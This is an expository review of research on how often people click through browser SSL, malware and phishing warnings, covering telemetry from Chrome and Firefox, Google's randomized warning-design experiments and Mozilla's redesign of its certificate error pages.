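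If every participant who blamed the laboratory setting for ignoring the warning would have turned back at home, the click-through rates would have been between 30% and 40%. That correction is probably too large, because people who have just ignored a security warning in front of a researcher have an obvious reason to say they would normally be more careful. But the 2013 field study found a rate of 33% for a similar Firefox warning, so the correction may not be far off.

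### Which results hold up

The laboratory rates are poor estimates of what people do at home. Three of these experiments showed participants Internet Explorer 7's SSL warning on a bank's website. The click-through rate was 36% for people using their own accounts in Schechter's experiment, 90% in Sunshine's and 72% in Sotirakopoulos's. The warning was essentially the same in all three, but differences in the participants, the tasks and what participants had seen beforehand moved the rate by more than 50 points.

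Comparing warnings within one experiment is safer. If the laboratory makes everyone feel protected, it should raise the figures for every warning tested there, but a difference between two warnings can remain. In Egelman's experiment, the best example, feeling safe might explain why 90% of the people who got the passive warning gave their information away, but nobody in the Firefox group did so in the same laboratory with the same experimenter behind them.

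Even so, a difference between warnings may not replicate. Sunshine and colleagues found that Firefox 3's warning did much better than Internet Explorer's, by 35 percentage points on the bank task. In the replication, Firefox 3.5's very similar warning did slightly worse than Internet Explorer's. Pressure to finish the task may have pushed nearly everyone in the second experiment through both warnings, hiding a real difference. Or the first difference may have been partly luck. With 100 people split among five designs, about 20 saw each warning, so a 35-point difference was about seven people.

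The evidence for interrupting users is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular SSL warning. Several experiments with different methods found that people overlooked passive indicators, and the one direct comparison found a very large advantage for warnings that require a response. Ranking two full-page warnings is much harder. A researcher needs about 390 people for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click-through rates of 55% and 45% at the usual 5% significance threshold. None of these laboratory studies had nearly that many participants, but a browser maker can recruit them from its own users in minutes.

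## How often people click through in everyday browsing

Akhawe and Felt used telemetry, the usage statistics that a browser sends to its maker, to record what Chrome and Firefox users did at 25,405,944 warnings between late April and early July 2013. These users were browsing outside a laboratory, with no assigned task, made-up password or experimenter watching. They usually turned back at malware and phishing warnings in both browsers and at Firefox's SSL warning, but they clicked through Chrome's SSL warning 70.2% of the time.

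### Who took part and what the browsers recorded

Each browser asked new users whether they would share usage data, although some pre-release versions shared it by default. When sharing was on, the browser counted how often it showed each kind of warning and how often the user clicked through or left. Its reports included the operating system and browser version, but not the site or the user's age, sex or education.

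About 1% of Firefox users had agreed to share data. In Chrome, SSL warnings appeared on 4,491,767 participating installations, malware warnings on 2,148,026 and phishing warnings on 204,462. The average was 3.7 SSL warnings per installation in about five weeks, so many users are in the data more than once. Akhawe and Felt removed a few Chrome installations that had produced unusually many warnings and probably belonged to web crawlers or malware researchers. They could not do this for Firefox, because its data did not link reports from the same user. They doubted that this mattered, since the removed Chrome installations had produced less than 1% of Chrome's warnings.

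Chrome supplied 91% of all the impressions. Firefox's SSL click-through rate is based on only 10,976, all from users of the beta version, a test release that runs several weeks ahead of the standard one. The sample is this small because the original logging code had to be corrected, and the corrected code had reached only pre-release versions of Firefox when the study ended. The original code counted warnings that filled the whole tab together with those that Firefox sometimes showed inside frames, which are smaller pages embedded in a web page. Users might never notice a warning inside a frame, and including these warnings gave a click-through rate of 4.3%. Without them, the rate was 33.0%. Chrome never showed warnings inside frames.

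With 10,976 impressions, chance should move the rate by only about one percentage point either way. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people who choose to run test software may behave differently from everyone else. Akhawe and Felt also give Firefox's SSL rate as 32.2% and 31.6% elsewhere, without explaining the differences. Weighting their rates for each operating system by impressions gives 33.0%.

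### The rates for each warning

All the figures in this table come from the standard releases, apart from Firefox's SSL rate.

| Warning | Firefox click-through | Firefox impressions | Chrome click-through | Chrome impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1,968,707 | 23.2% | 5,946,057 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 89,948 | 18.0% | 381,027 |
| SSL | 33.0% | 10,976 | 70.2% | 16,363,048 |

Akhawe and Felt count every warning except Chrome's SSL warning as a success, because each one stopped about 70% or more of the attempted visits. That contradicted the common belief among security experts that users ignore browser warnings. But Akhawe and Felt's own target for malware and phishing warnings is a click-through rate close to 0%. At a rate of 18.0%, the Chrome users in the study clicked through warnings to suspected phishing sites about 69,000 times in five weeks. Some of them will have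 left without typing anything.

Firefox users clicked through phishing warnings slightly more often than malware warnings. Akhawe and Felt call this rational, because a malware site can infect a computer as soon as the page opens, while a phishing site has to trick the user into giving up information. But the difference was less than two percentage points, and Chrome users clicked through malware warnings more often than phishing warnings.

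Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings also varied by week, from 11.2% to 24.9% since Google introduced that version of the warning in August 2012, while Firefox's stayed within one point of its monthly average. Akhawe and Felt think the reason was how the browsers handled material from other sites. If a well-known news site loaded an advertisement from a malicious domain, Chrome replaced the whole news page with a warning, which readers who trusted the site might not believe, whereas Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed no warning. Chrome's 23.2% is near the top of its weekly range, so the gap between the two browsers may usually have been smaller than in the table.

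A few large attacks could similarly affect a phishing rate. Oest and colleagues later found that a small number of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of phishing victims, so one month's rate may depend on how convincing a few fake sites were. However, Akhawe and Felt did not see large week-to-week changes in their phishing rates.

### Linux users and early adopters

Click-through rates also varied by operating system and release channel, which is the version of the browser a user chooses to receive. Beta, developer and nightly versions are each earlier and less stable than the last. In this table, Firefox's SSL rates by operating system come from the beta version.

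| Users | Malware, Firefox | Malware, Chrome | Phishing, Firefox | Phishing, Chrome | SSL, Firefox | SSL, Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 7.1% | 23.5% | 8.9% | 17.9% | 32.5% | 71.1% |
| Mac | 11.2% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 39.3% | 68.8% |
| Linux | 18.2% | 13.9% | 34.8% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 64.2% |
| Standard release | 7.2% | 23.2% | 9.1% | 18.0% | – | 70.2% |
| Beta | 8.7% | 22.0% | 11.2% | 28.1% | 32.2% | 73.3% |
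| Developer | 9.4% | 28.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 75.9% |
| Nightly | 7.1% | 54.8% | 25.9% | 20.4% | 43.0% | 74.0% |

Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people may be more willing to click through, either because they trust their computer's defences or because they are curious about a blocked site. They assume, but did not test, that Linux users and early adopters have more technical skill. Linux users might reasonably worry less about malware, which rarely targets them, but Linux does not protect a password typed into a phishing page.

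The pattern has several exceptions. Linux users had the lowest rate for Chrome's malware warning, and nightly users of Firefox clicked through malware warnings no more often than users of the standard release. Some of the highest rates are based on very few impressions. The 34.8% for phishing warnings in Firefox on Linux is based on 112 impressions, or about 39 click-throughs, and the 58.7% for SSL warnings on 58 impressions. One security researcher opening phishing pages for work could have produced many of those 39 click-throughs, and Akhawe and Felt could not remove such a person from the Firefox data.

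Something similar may explain the 54.8% click-through rate for malware warnings in Chrome's nightly version. Its users saw 58 malware warnings for every phishing warning, compared with 16 in the standard release. Perhaps some were visiting infected sites on purpose. Skill may still make people more willing to click through, but this is weak evidence for it.

### How people behaved on the SSL warning page

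Akhawe and Felt also looked for signs that people had paid attention to the SSL warning. Chrome's warning described the particular certificate error in its main text. Firefox described it only in a second box, which people had to open and confirm to proceed. The table compares Chrome's click-through rates with the share of people who confirmed after opening Firefox's box.

| Certificate error | Share of Chrome's SSL warnings | Chrome click-through | Firefox confirmation |
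|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 80.3% |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 80.7% |

In Chrome, the click-through rate was 24 percentage points higher for warnings about untrusted issuers than for warnings about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign that at least some people were paying attention to the warnings. They suggest that an expired certificate surprises users because the site used to load without a warning, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer triggers one on every visit.

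But people might have been responding to the site without reading the description of the error. If untrusted certificates are mostly on unimportant sites, users would click through those warnings more often anyway. Akhawe and Felt reject this explanation because the type of error made little difference to how often Firefox users confirmed. However, Firefox's figures cover only people who had already clicked past the main warning, so they leave out anyone who turned back at once because the site mattered to them.

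The Firefox data are slight evidence that the site did matter. Untrusted issuers were involved in 73% of the errors in Firefox's second box, compared with 56% in Chrome's warnings. Akhawe and Felt say this may be because Firefox users were more likely to open the box when the issuer was untrusted. If so, something else must have influenced them, such as the kind of site, because Firefox's main page did not show what the error was.

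Repeat visits could also account for part of the difference in Chrome. Someone who regularly uses a site with an untrusted certificate adds another click-through on each visit, while an expired certificate stops causing warnings once the site's owner renews it.

Chrome also timed how long people spent on SSL warnings, starting when the warning came to the front of the screen. Among people who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who left. Akhawe and Felt infer that clicking through often involves less thought than leaving. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1.5 seconds is enough for six words, so many of those who clicked through cannot have read the page. Some may have recognised it from an earlier visit and already decided. The longer times for leaving are harder to interpret, because someone who left the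 warning open while doing something else and later closed the tab would count as having spent a long time on it.

People decided fastest on the most common error, an untrusted issuer. About half of those decisions came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for wrong names and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, in which people pay less attention to a warning they see often.

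People decided one second faster on warnings for untrusted issuers than on those for expired certificates, partly because a larger share of them proceeded. People who proceed decide faster than people who leave, and Chrome's timings for each error combined the two groups. A rough calculation from the paper's timing data suggests that this accounts for about a third of a second of the difference. The rest is consistent with fatigue, but people might also decide faster on sites they know.

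Hardly anyone asked for more information. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of SSL warnings. Nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details", and only 3% of the people who reached the second box looked at the certificate. Users may still have read the main text, but browser makers can't rely on links like these to convey anything users need to decide.

The strongest sign of deliberate choice is that people unticked a checkbox in Firefox's second dialog box 21.3% of the time. The checkbox was ticked by default and made the browser store the exception permanently. Akhawe and Felt think these users remained wary of the site even if they chose to visit it. Unticking the checkbox requires noticing it and understanding roughly what it does, although some people may have unticked it because they never expected to return.

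If beta users behaved like everyone else, people opened the second box at about 39% of Firefox's SSL warnings, so they unticked the checkbox at about 8% of all warnings. Of the people who opened the box, 14.6% cancelled, which suggests that some had second thoughts.

### Why Chrome's SSL rate was 37 points higher

Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings at about twice the rate of Firefox users, and the gap was slightly wider, at 40 percentage points, among beta users of both browsers. Some of the gap, and possibly most of it, came from differences in which warnings the browsers showed and how often they repeated them, so the rates don't directly measure how willing each group was to take a risk.

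Users needed one click to get past Chrome's SSL warning and three to get past Firefox's, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks caused the gap in click-through rates. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome had the higher click-through rates for both. In Firefox's SSL warning, about 85% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps.

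The high rate at the last step is weak evidence of how people responded to the earlier ones, because anyone put off by the process would probably have left by then. Akhawe and Felt had no data on how many people gave up between the first click and the second. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings differed from Firefox's in more than the number of clicks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of extra clicks either.

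The pages also looked different: Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Akhawe and Felt thought appearance contributed to the gap but was probably not the main cause, because the browsers' malware and phishing warnings also looked different, yet their click-through rates were only about ten points apart (in fact 16 for malware and 9 for phishing). That comparison cannot measure the effect of the SSL page's own appearance. Google later tested that effect by showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning.

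Akhawe and Felt use the same comparison to argue that differences between the two browsers' users account for only a few percentage points. If Chrome's users simply took more risks, they should also have clicked through far more malware and phishing warnings. The argument is reasonable, but people who are relaxed about certificate errors may still be careful about malware.

The browsers' rates also differed because Chrome's left out the one-fifth of its SSL warnings that users could not bypass, which appeared on important sites such as PayPal. Firefox's rate included nearly all the warnings on such sites, where people may be more cautious.

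To find the largest possible effect, suppose that Chrome had allowed users to bypass those warnings and every one of them had turned back. The other 80% of warnings would still have a click-through rate of 70.2%:

0.80 × 70.2% + 0.20 × 0% ≈ 56.2%

Chrome's rate would have fallen by 14 points if none of these people had clicked through. Akhawe and Felt put the effect at up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Both figures are upper limits, because some people would certainly have clicked through. If they had done so at half the usual rate (35.1%), Chrome's overall rate would have been about 63.2%, a fall of 7 points.

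The remaining cause is that Firefox saved decisions to proceed and Chrome did not, so the same behaviour could produce a higher click-through rate in Chrome. To see how many repeat visits would be needed to explain the gap, let q be the number of sites a user leaves, p the number she decides to visit, and k the average number of visits to each of those.

Rate if the browser remembers = p ÷ (p + q)

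Rate if the browser does not remember = kp ÷ (kp + q)

For Akhawe and Felt's user who left one site and visited another nine times, p and q are both 1 and k is 9, so the rates are 1 ÷ 2 = 50% and 9 ÷ 10 = 90%. The ratio of click-throughs to departures is p ÷ q in the browser that remembers and kp ÷ q in the one that does not, so dividing the second ratio by the first gives k. For the rates in the study:

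k = (70.2 ÷ 29.8) ÷ (33.0 ÷ 67.0) ≈ 4.8

If users of both browsers made the same choices, an average of about five visits to each accepted site would produce the entire 37-point gap. With the 56.2% rate for Chrome, which assumes nobody would have bypassed the warnings on important sites, the average needed falls to about 2.6 visits.

Those numbers are plausible. Someone might open the settings page of an office printer or an old college website several times a month. Firefox users could also have saved their exceptions long before the study, so their visits in June 2013 would have produced no warnings. But some Firefox users unticked the checkbox and would have seen the warning again, and the calculation assumes that people never return to a site they have left.

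Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people revisited sites with certificate errors, so the true effect is unknown. They also point out that repeated warnings may change people's behaviour as well as the count, because each extra warning is probably a false alarm and users may learn to pay less attention to the next. Google later tested how long Chrome should remember a decision.

The 37-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Chrome users cared less about security. Whatever the main cause, Chrome's high rate was still a problem for Google, because its users dismissed seven out of ten of the SSL warnings they could bypass.

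### What the statistics leave out

Everyone in the study had agreed to send data to a browser maker or was using a version that did so by default. Akhawe and Felt think such people may be more inclined to click through dialogs and less worried about privacy, in which case the click-through rates for the whole population would be lower. That is plausible, but the opposite bias is also possible, because people who trust Google or Mozilla enough to send it usage data may also trust its warnings. Only 1% of Firefox users took part, so even a large sample can't show which bias is present.

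Akhawe and Felt also could not identify the site behind an SSL warning or tell whether the cause was a badly configured server, a Wi-Fi login page or an attacker. If one SSL warning in a thousand came from a real attack, the overall click-through rate would be at most a tenth of a percentage point higher if users clicked through all of those warnings than if they clicked through none. A rate of 33% or 70% is therefore almost no evidence of how people respond to a real attack.

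This is much less of a problem for phishing warnings, which are rarely false alarms.

Telemetry also misses people who leave a warning and then open the site in another browser. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, a later study by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, examined 75 discussions on Chrome's help forum about one kind of certificate error. In 19% of them, users mentioned that the site worked in another browser or that they would switch to one to reach it. People who post on a help forum are unusually determined to solve a problem, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower.

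### Chrome's rates in 2018

Stark and colleagues also published newer click-through rates from Chrome. In the week ending 2 July 2018, users clicked through 28.0% of the certificate warnings they could bypass. Two months later, the rate was 28.2%. For malware and phishing warnings combined, the rate was 4.9%.

| Chrome warning | 2013 | July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL | 70.2% | 28.0% |
| Malware | 23.2% | 4.9% (with phishing) |
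| Phishing | 18.0% | 4.9% (with malware) |

The fall is too large to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. By 2018, Google had redesigned the SSL warning, started to save users' decisions and removed some false alarms. The sample had also changed, because since October 2016 Chrome had collected usage statistics unless the user opted out. The 2018 figures should therefore represent ordinary users better than the 2013 figures, which came from volunteers. If those volunteers clicked through more readily than other people, the change in sample explains part of the apparent improvement.

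Users still clicked through Chrome's Certificate Transparency warnings at a much higher rate, 47.8% in July 2018 and 49.0% in September, although the page looked almost the same as Chrome's other certificate warnings. Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities record new certificates in public logs so that a site's owner can spot one issued without permission. Chrome had begun to require proof of logging for some certificates and showed the warning when the proof was missing.

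These errors often occurred on important sites. Eight of the ten sites that caused the most errors in early September belonged to governments, and four of the top ten in early July offered financial services. The 15-point upper limit assumes that nobody would have bypassed a warning on PayPal in 2013, which these figures make doubtful. People may be more careful on an important site, but they may also be more determined to reach it, perhaps to pay a bill. Stark and colleagues did not test which sites or users accounted for the higher rate, and a few large government sites could have strongly influenced it.

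Newer click-through rates are hard to find. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* reports that 3% of Firefox users see a certificate warning on any given day. It also describes redesigned warning pages, tested around the end of 2018. In a survey, between 4.7% and 8.5% of people shown the new pages said they would try another browser, compared with 10% to 11.3% of those shown Chrome's. Such answers are a poor guide to behaviour, since many more people had clicked through SSL warnings in the laboratory than had said they would in a survey. Mozilla also compared the old and new pages among real Firefox users, but reported only that the new ones did not significantly reduce use of the browser. Thompson and colleagues reported how many warnings people saw in Google's 2025 trial of warnings for HTTP sites, but not the share they clicked through.

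## How the design of the warning page changes the click-through rate

The click-through rate for SSL warnings in 2013 was 37 percentage points higher in Chrome than in Firefox, but the design of the page was only one possible cause. To isolate its effect, Google showed both designs to comparable Chrome users, as Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) describe in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*. They believed this was the first published field experiment on the design of browser warnings under realistic conditions.

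### Firefox's page inside Chrome

The experiment ran from 22 to 31 August 2013 in the US English version of Chrome 29 for desktops and laptops. The first time a copy of Chrome was about to show an SSL warning, it randomly selected one of seven pages, each with a 1.4% chance, and used that page for all later warnings. The other 90.2% of copies showed the normal warning and were not part of the experiment. The results cover 130,754 impressions from users who had agreed to share statistics with Google.

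| Page shown in Chrome | Click-through | Impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's normal page | 67.9% | 17,479 |
| Chrome's page with a policeman | 68.9% | 17,977 |
| Chrome's page with a criminal | 66.5% | 18,049 |
| Chrome's page with a red traffic light | 68.8% | 18,084 |
| Copy of Firefox's page | 56.1% | 20,023 |
| Copy of Firefox's page without its human figure | 55.9% | 19,297 |
| Copy of Firefox's page in Google's style | 55.8% | 19,845 |

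Showing a copy of Firefox's warning page in Chrome cut the click-through rate by about 12 percentage points. Users were randomly assigned a page, and Chrome did not keep their decisions whichever page it showed, so neither differences between users nor saved decisions can explain the drop.

Adding pictures to the warning had almost no effect on the click-through rate. Felt and colleagues tried them because psychologists had found that people behave more considerately near images of watching eyes. They tested a policeman and a criminal, both staring at the user, and a traffic light, which signalled "stop" without a face. The policeman did slightly worse than no picture, and removing the human figure from the copy of the Firefox warning made no difference.

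The image of a criminal lowered the click-through rate by 1.4 points, which was statistically significant. Felt and colleagues suggest that it may have frightened people a little. But a difference this small may not be real, because the image of a policeman raised the rate by 1.0 point, and the significance test treated every impression as independent although some people saw several warnings.

Adding Google's colours and buttons to the Firefox copy didn't change its click-through rate either. The team had expected them to raise the rate by making the warning look like an ordinary Google page. They had now ruled out the picture and the styling, so they suspected that Firefox's page worked better because of its wording, layout or default button.

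### How much of the gap between browsers came from design

Felt and colleagues estimated that design accounted for 12 to 20 of the 37 points between the two browsers. The lower figure comes straight from the experiment:

67.9% − 56.1% = 11.8 points

The upper figure adds an allowance for the dialog box that the real Firefox opened after its warning page. Chrome couldn't copy the box, which asked whether to save the decision permanently, because Chrome had no such feature. Akhawe and Felt had found that about 15% of the people who reached the box turned back. If Chrome users had done the same, the box would have lowered the rate further:

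15% × 56.1% ≈ 8.4 points

11.8 + 8.4 ≈ 20 points

Design therefore explains between a third and just over half of the gap. The upper figure is less certain because Chrome users might have responded differently to the box.

Saved decisions could plausibly account for the rest of the gap, between 56.1% for the Firefox copy and 33% in Firefox itself. That would take an average of only 2.6 visits to each accepted site, or 1.9 with the allowance for the dialog box, compared with about five to explain the whole gap.

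The Firefox copy may have protected fewer people than its click-through rate implies. All seven pages were equally likely to be selected, yet the three Firefox copies appeared about 19,700 times each and the four Chrome pages only about 17,900 times each. Perhaps people who turned back from the Firefox copy tried the site again and got another warning, as two of Egelman's participants did with Internet Explorer. Each time they turned back would lower the click-through rate, even if they eventually got through.

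Multiplying the click-through rates by the impressions gives about 12,200 click-throughs for the average Chrome page and 11,000 for the average Firefox copy. Click-throughs fell by only 9%, while the click-through rate fell by 18%, because the Firefox copies had more impressions. Felt and colleagues do not discuss the extra impressions, some of which could have come from a few users who saw unusually many warnings.

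Novelty may also explain part of the effect, since Chrome users had never seen this page in their browser. The click-through rate held steady over the ten-day experiment, and people who saw the page repeatedly responded no differently, but the team acknowledged that ten days may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

### Separating the words from the design

Google then designed its own new warning. Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand it, and they wanted even those who didn't read it to see which choice the browser recommended. They called the second aim opinionated design, which means making the recommended choice visually prominent and the risky one inconspicuous.

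The old page, in Chrome 36, had a paragraph about certificates and gave equal prominence to leaving and proceeding. The new text was shorter and had no technical terms. Its title was "Your connection is not private", and a single sentence warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The visual changes were:

- The button for leaving was bright blue, the style that other Google products use for the main action.
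- The option to proceed was a dark grey text link instead of a button.
- That link stayed out of sight until the user clicked "Advanced", which also revealed a technical explanation of the error.
- A red lock gave a sign of danger on a grey background. Google kept red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, which it considered higher-risk.

In the slides for a talk on the project, Felt graded both designs. The old design got an F and the new one an A, both for how attractive the safe choice was and for how unattractive the unsafe choice was. But the grade for clear instructions fell from B to C. The old text ended with an instruction not to proceed, while the new text had no instruction, so the button had to convey the advice.

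A simple comparison of the old and new pages could not have shown whether the words or the design mattered. The team therefore also tested the new words in the old design. From 24 June to 24 July 2014, pre-release versions of Chrome randomly assigned a small fraction of their English-language users to one of four pages:

| Text | Design | Adherence | Click-through | Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
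| Old | Old | 30.9% | 69.1% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 67.9% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 41.7% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 46.7% | 4,528 |

Changing only the warning's words raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and changing the design as well raised it by another 26.2. With samples this size, chance could move the first result by about two points either way, so the new words may have had no effect and are unlikely to have added much more than three points. The page with the new words and the old design also had a slightly larger button for proceeding, because the button's label was longer, and this could have cancelled out a small benefit from the words.

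The phrase "nearly 30%" in the paper's abstract is easy to misread because it omits the words "percentage points", which Felt and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. Adherence rose by 27.4 percentage points from 30.9%, a relative increase of 89%. For every 100 warnings, about 27 more ended with the user staying away from the site.

Repeated attempts are less of a worry here than in the 2013 experiment. If Chrome assigned equal numbers of users to each page, click-throughs fell from about 3,100 with the old page to about 1,900 with the new grey page, proportionally almost as much as the click-through rate fell.

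Felt and colleagues credit the improvement to the design, and the size of the difference makes that hard to dispute. But they did not test the old words in the new design, so they can't rule out that the shorter text helped by making the blue button stand out. They also changed the button, the link and the link's visibility together, so they can't tell which of these changes caused the improvement, or whether a page with the blue button and a visible link would have done nearly as well.

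The team first planned to use a yellow background because safety standards associate yellow with moderate risk, although the shade they needed barely met their guidelines for readable contrast. Yellow unexpectedly did five points worse than grey, and they dropped it without finding out why. Perhaps a blue button stands out less on a brightly coloured page.

### What happened after the release

Google released the grey version in Chrome 37 in August 2014 and compared adherence before and after:

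| Period | Adherence | Impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Last month of Chrome 36 | 37% | 24,747,395 |
| 26 August to 20 September 2014 | 62% | 20,214,251 |
| 7 December 2014 to 4 January 2015 | 61% | 26,529,405 |

This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the sites and users may have changed between periods. But the 25-point rise is close to the 27.4 points in the experiment, and it appeared among users of the standard release, who are more typical than people who install pre-release software.

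Felt and colleagues thought the lasting improvement showed that novelty was not the only cause. They noted that most users see at most one SSL warning a month, so few people were tired of the old warning. But a typical user had therefore seen the new page no more than about five times by January, and it may still have felt unfamiliar. The click-through rate of 28% in 2018 is better evidence that the improvement lasted, although Google had made other changes by then.

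Google saw a similar improvement after redesigning its warnings about malicious downloads. According to The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates*, users had installed about 29% of the downloads that Chrome identified as malware, and the share fell below 5% after changes in Chrome 32. Felt's *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings* lists several of these changes, including ones to the bar that shows a finished download, the page that lists all downloads and a final confirmation. Google published no control group, so these figures are only supporting evidence that design can have a large effect.

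### Later tests of wording

Other researchers also found that rewording a full-page warning made little difference to behaviour. Malkin, Mathur and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized Security Messaging*, wrote browser warnings to suit five styles of decision-making, on the theory that people respond best to information that fits how they decide. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) report in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* that the personalised messages had no significant effect on whether people followed the warnings.

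Kaiser and colleagues tested full-page warnings for websites that present deliberately false stories as news. They paid 238 Americans to look up facts with a simulated search engine. In two of the four tasks, the first useful result that a participant clicked brought up one of eight warnings. The starkest had a skull on a red background and only the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous". Others explained in black text on white that the site contained false or misleading information.

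Participants clicked through 16% of the warnings. They went to another source after 86% of the warnings, compared with 19% of the tasks without one. The warnings that participants found most informative did not change behaviour significantly more than the least informative ones, and the most frightening did no better than the least frightening. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that participants changed source because of friction, meaning that going back took less effort than reading the warning and deciding whether to believe it, but they did not test this explanation in that experiment.

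People could easily turn back because they could find the same answer in another article, whereas someone trying to reach her own bank has no substitute. Some comparisons also relied on very few warnings, with one design shown only 17 times, so a ten-point difference between two pages could easily have gone undetected. The results are consistent with Google's finding about text, but they are not strong independent confirmation of it.

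### Do extra clicks stop people?

The evidence on whether extra clicks lower the click-through rate looks contradictory. On copies of the Firefox warning shown in Chrome, people had to click "I Understand the Risks" to reveal a second button that let them proceed. Felt and colleagues found that 98% of those who clicked the first button also clicked the second. In Firefox itself, only about 85% of the people who opened the later dialog box proceeded.

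For the Firefox copy, the extra button lowered the overall click-through rate by only about one percentage point, from 57.2% to 56.1%. Felt and colleagues estimated that the dialog box lowered the rate by eight points. The effects probably differed because the button needed only another click on the same page, while the dialog box opened in its own window and contained technical information about the error. Felt and colleagues conclude that the effect of an extra step may depend on its complexity.

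These figures leave out anyone who never takes the first step. The word "Advanced" on Chrome's new page indicates much less clearly than Firefox's "I Understand the Risks" that people can still reach the site. Some people who wanted to continue may have stopped at that page, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how many.

Google's design is therefore open to the objection that hiding the link may obstruct people instead of persuading them. The results for the new text strengthen this objection. In surveys, the text slightly improved people's understanding of the threat, but in the experiment it barely changed what they did, so those who turned back apparently didn't do so because the page had given them better reasons.

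Felt and colleagues agree that a warning should not work by "confusing, frustrating, or tricking" people. They think hiding the link could instead help convince undecided users, because looking for it takes some effort, its absence from the main page shows that the browser advises against proceeding, and the extra click gives people slightly longer to think. They also made "Advanced" one of only two actions on the page, hoping people would try it before getting frustrated.

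Felt and colleagues could not measure how many people got stuck and gave up or switched browsers. They watched Chrome's help centre and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the link. This is weak evidence, because someone who doesn't know the link exists would be more likely to complain that Chrome had blocked the site. In a small usability study of Firefox's later redesign, Mozilla found that half the participants either did not notice a similar "Advanced" button or saw no reason to click it, though some of them may have been content to leave.

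The reply is convincing about people who have no firm plan to proceed, because a prominent recommendation helps them even if they never learn what a certificate is. It is less convincing about someone who has good reason to think the warning is a false alarm but can't find the link to proceed. SSL warnings are usually false alarms, so most of the 27 extra visits prevented per 100 warnings were probably to harmless sites. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse one stolen password is than many lost visits. Phishing warnings are rarely wrong, so this objection to hiding the link is much weaker for them. Felt and colleagues themselves suggest that other designers consider versions that keep the option to proceed visible.

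### Mozilla's redesign

Mozilla faced the same trade-off between keeping people off unsafe sites and keeping them from switching browsers when it redesigned Firefox's certificate warnings for release in 2019. Mozilla's *Enable SSL_CERT_VERIFICATION_ERRORS histogram on release*, a 2018 entry in its public record of software changes, notes that over 20% of beta users saw a certificate error page in a week. Firefox could therefore have lost many users even if only a small share of those who saw the page switched browsers.

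The new page used opinionated design, with a bright blue "Go Back (Recommended)" button beside a grey one marked "Advanced…". Clicking the grey button revealed an explanation of the error and another grey button, "Accept the Risk and Continue". Mozilla moved its advice on what to do about the error to the main page because few people open advanced sections. It also said that it did not want to be a "big brother browser" or to frustrate people with many extra clicks.

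Mozilla chose a warning icon instead of a policeman or a robber, noting that researchers disputed whether such pictures work. It added a yellow border to pages that users could bypass, as a further deterrent. Google's yellow background had done worse than a grey one, but that result may not apply to a border, which leaves the area around the text and buttons unchanged. Mozilla reported no separate test of the border.

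The redesign also replaced Firefox's separate dialog box with a single button on the page that added the exception (Gupta, 2018, *Update for "Improving the cert-error pages for Firefox"*). Gupta, an intern on the project, hoped the new pages would help people make an informed choice. Removing the box made it easier to act on a deliberate choice, but by Felt and colleagues' reasoning it should also have raised the click-through rate.

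Mozilla said that three studies showed it had met its goals. The usability study had eight participants and led to changes in the draft. In the survey, the share of people who said they would try to ignore the warning was 22% to 50% lower with the new pages than with the old ones, and the share who said they would try another browser was 29% to 60% lower. Both ranges are relative reductions.

The third study, a comparison among real Firefox users, was meant to test whether the new design drove people away, not whether it made them safer. It found no harm, so Mozilla included the new pages in Firefox 66, according to its *Enable new certificate error pages on Release*. This result supports Mozilla's claim about keeping users. Mozilla offered only the survey as evidence for its safety claim, and gave no click-through rate to show whether the more prominent safe choice made up for the missing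 dialog box.

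## What people understand from a warning

When Felt and colleagues rewrote Chrome's SSL warning in 2014, they wanted people to understand where the threat comes from, which data are at risk and how likely a false alarm is. With an SSL warning, the threat is on the network, and only the user's data on that site are at risk. A false alarm is less likely on a well-run site than on a neglected one.

### Viruses and trustworthy banks

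Many people who see an SSL warning think of viruses. In an interview study that Felt and colleagues cite, researchers showed computer warnings to 20 novices and 10 people with training or experience in computer security. Sixteen of the novices said something wrong about certificates. Some thought the certificate warning had to do with antivirus software or security updates, and one described a certificate as a kind of plug-in. The interviewers suspected that novices assume viruses are involved in any security problem.

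Sunshine and colleagues found similar confusion in their survey of 409 people. According to Felt and colleagues, fewer than half of the respondents could accurately explain an SSL warning in their own words, and some thought it was about viruses or worms. One wrote, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". Using a Mac doesn't protect against someone who intercepts the connection, though it might help against viruses.

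*A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022), a survey in 12 countries, cites work in which users confused encryption with authentication. Someone who thinks a secure connection is just an encrypted one has little reason to worry when the browser can't verify the site's identity.

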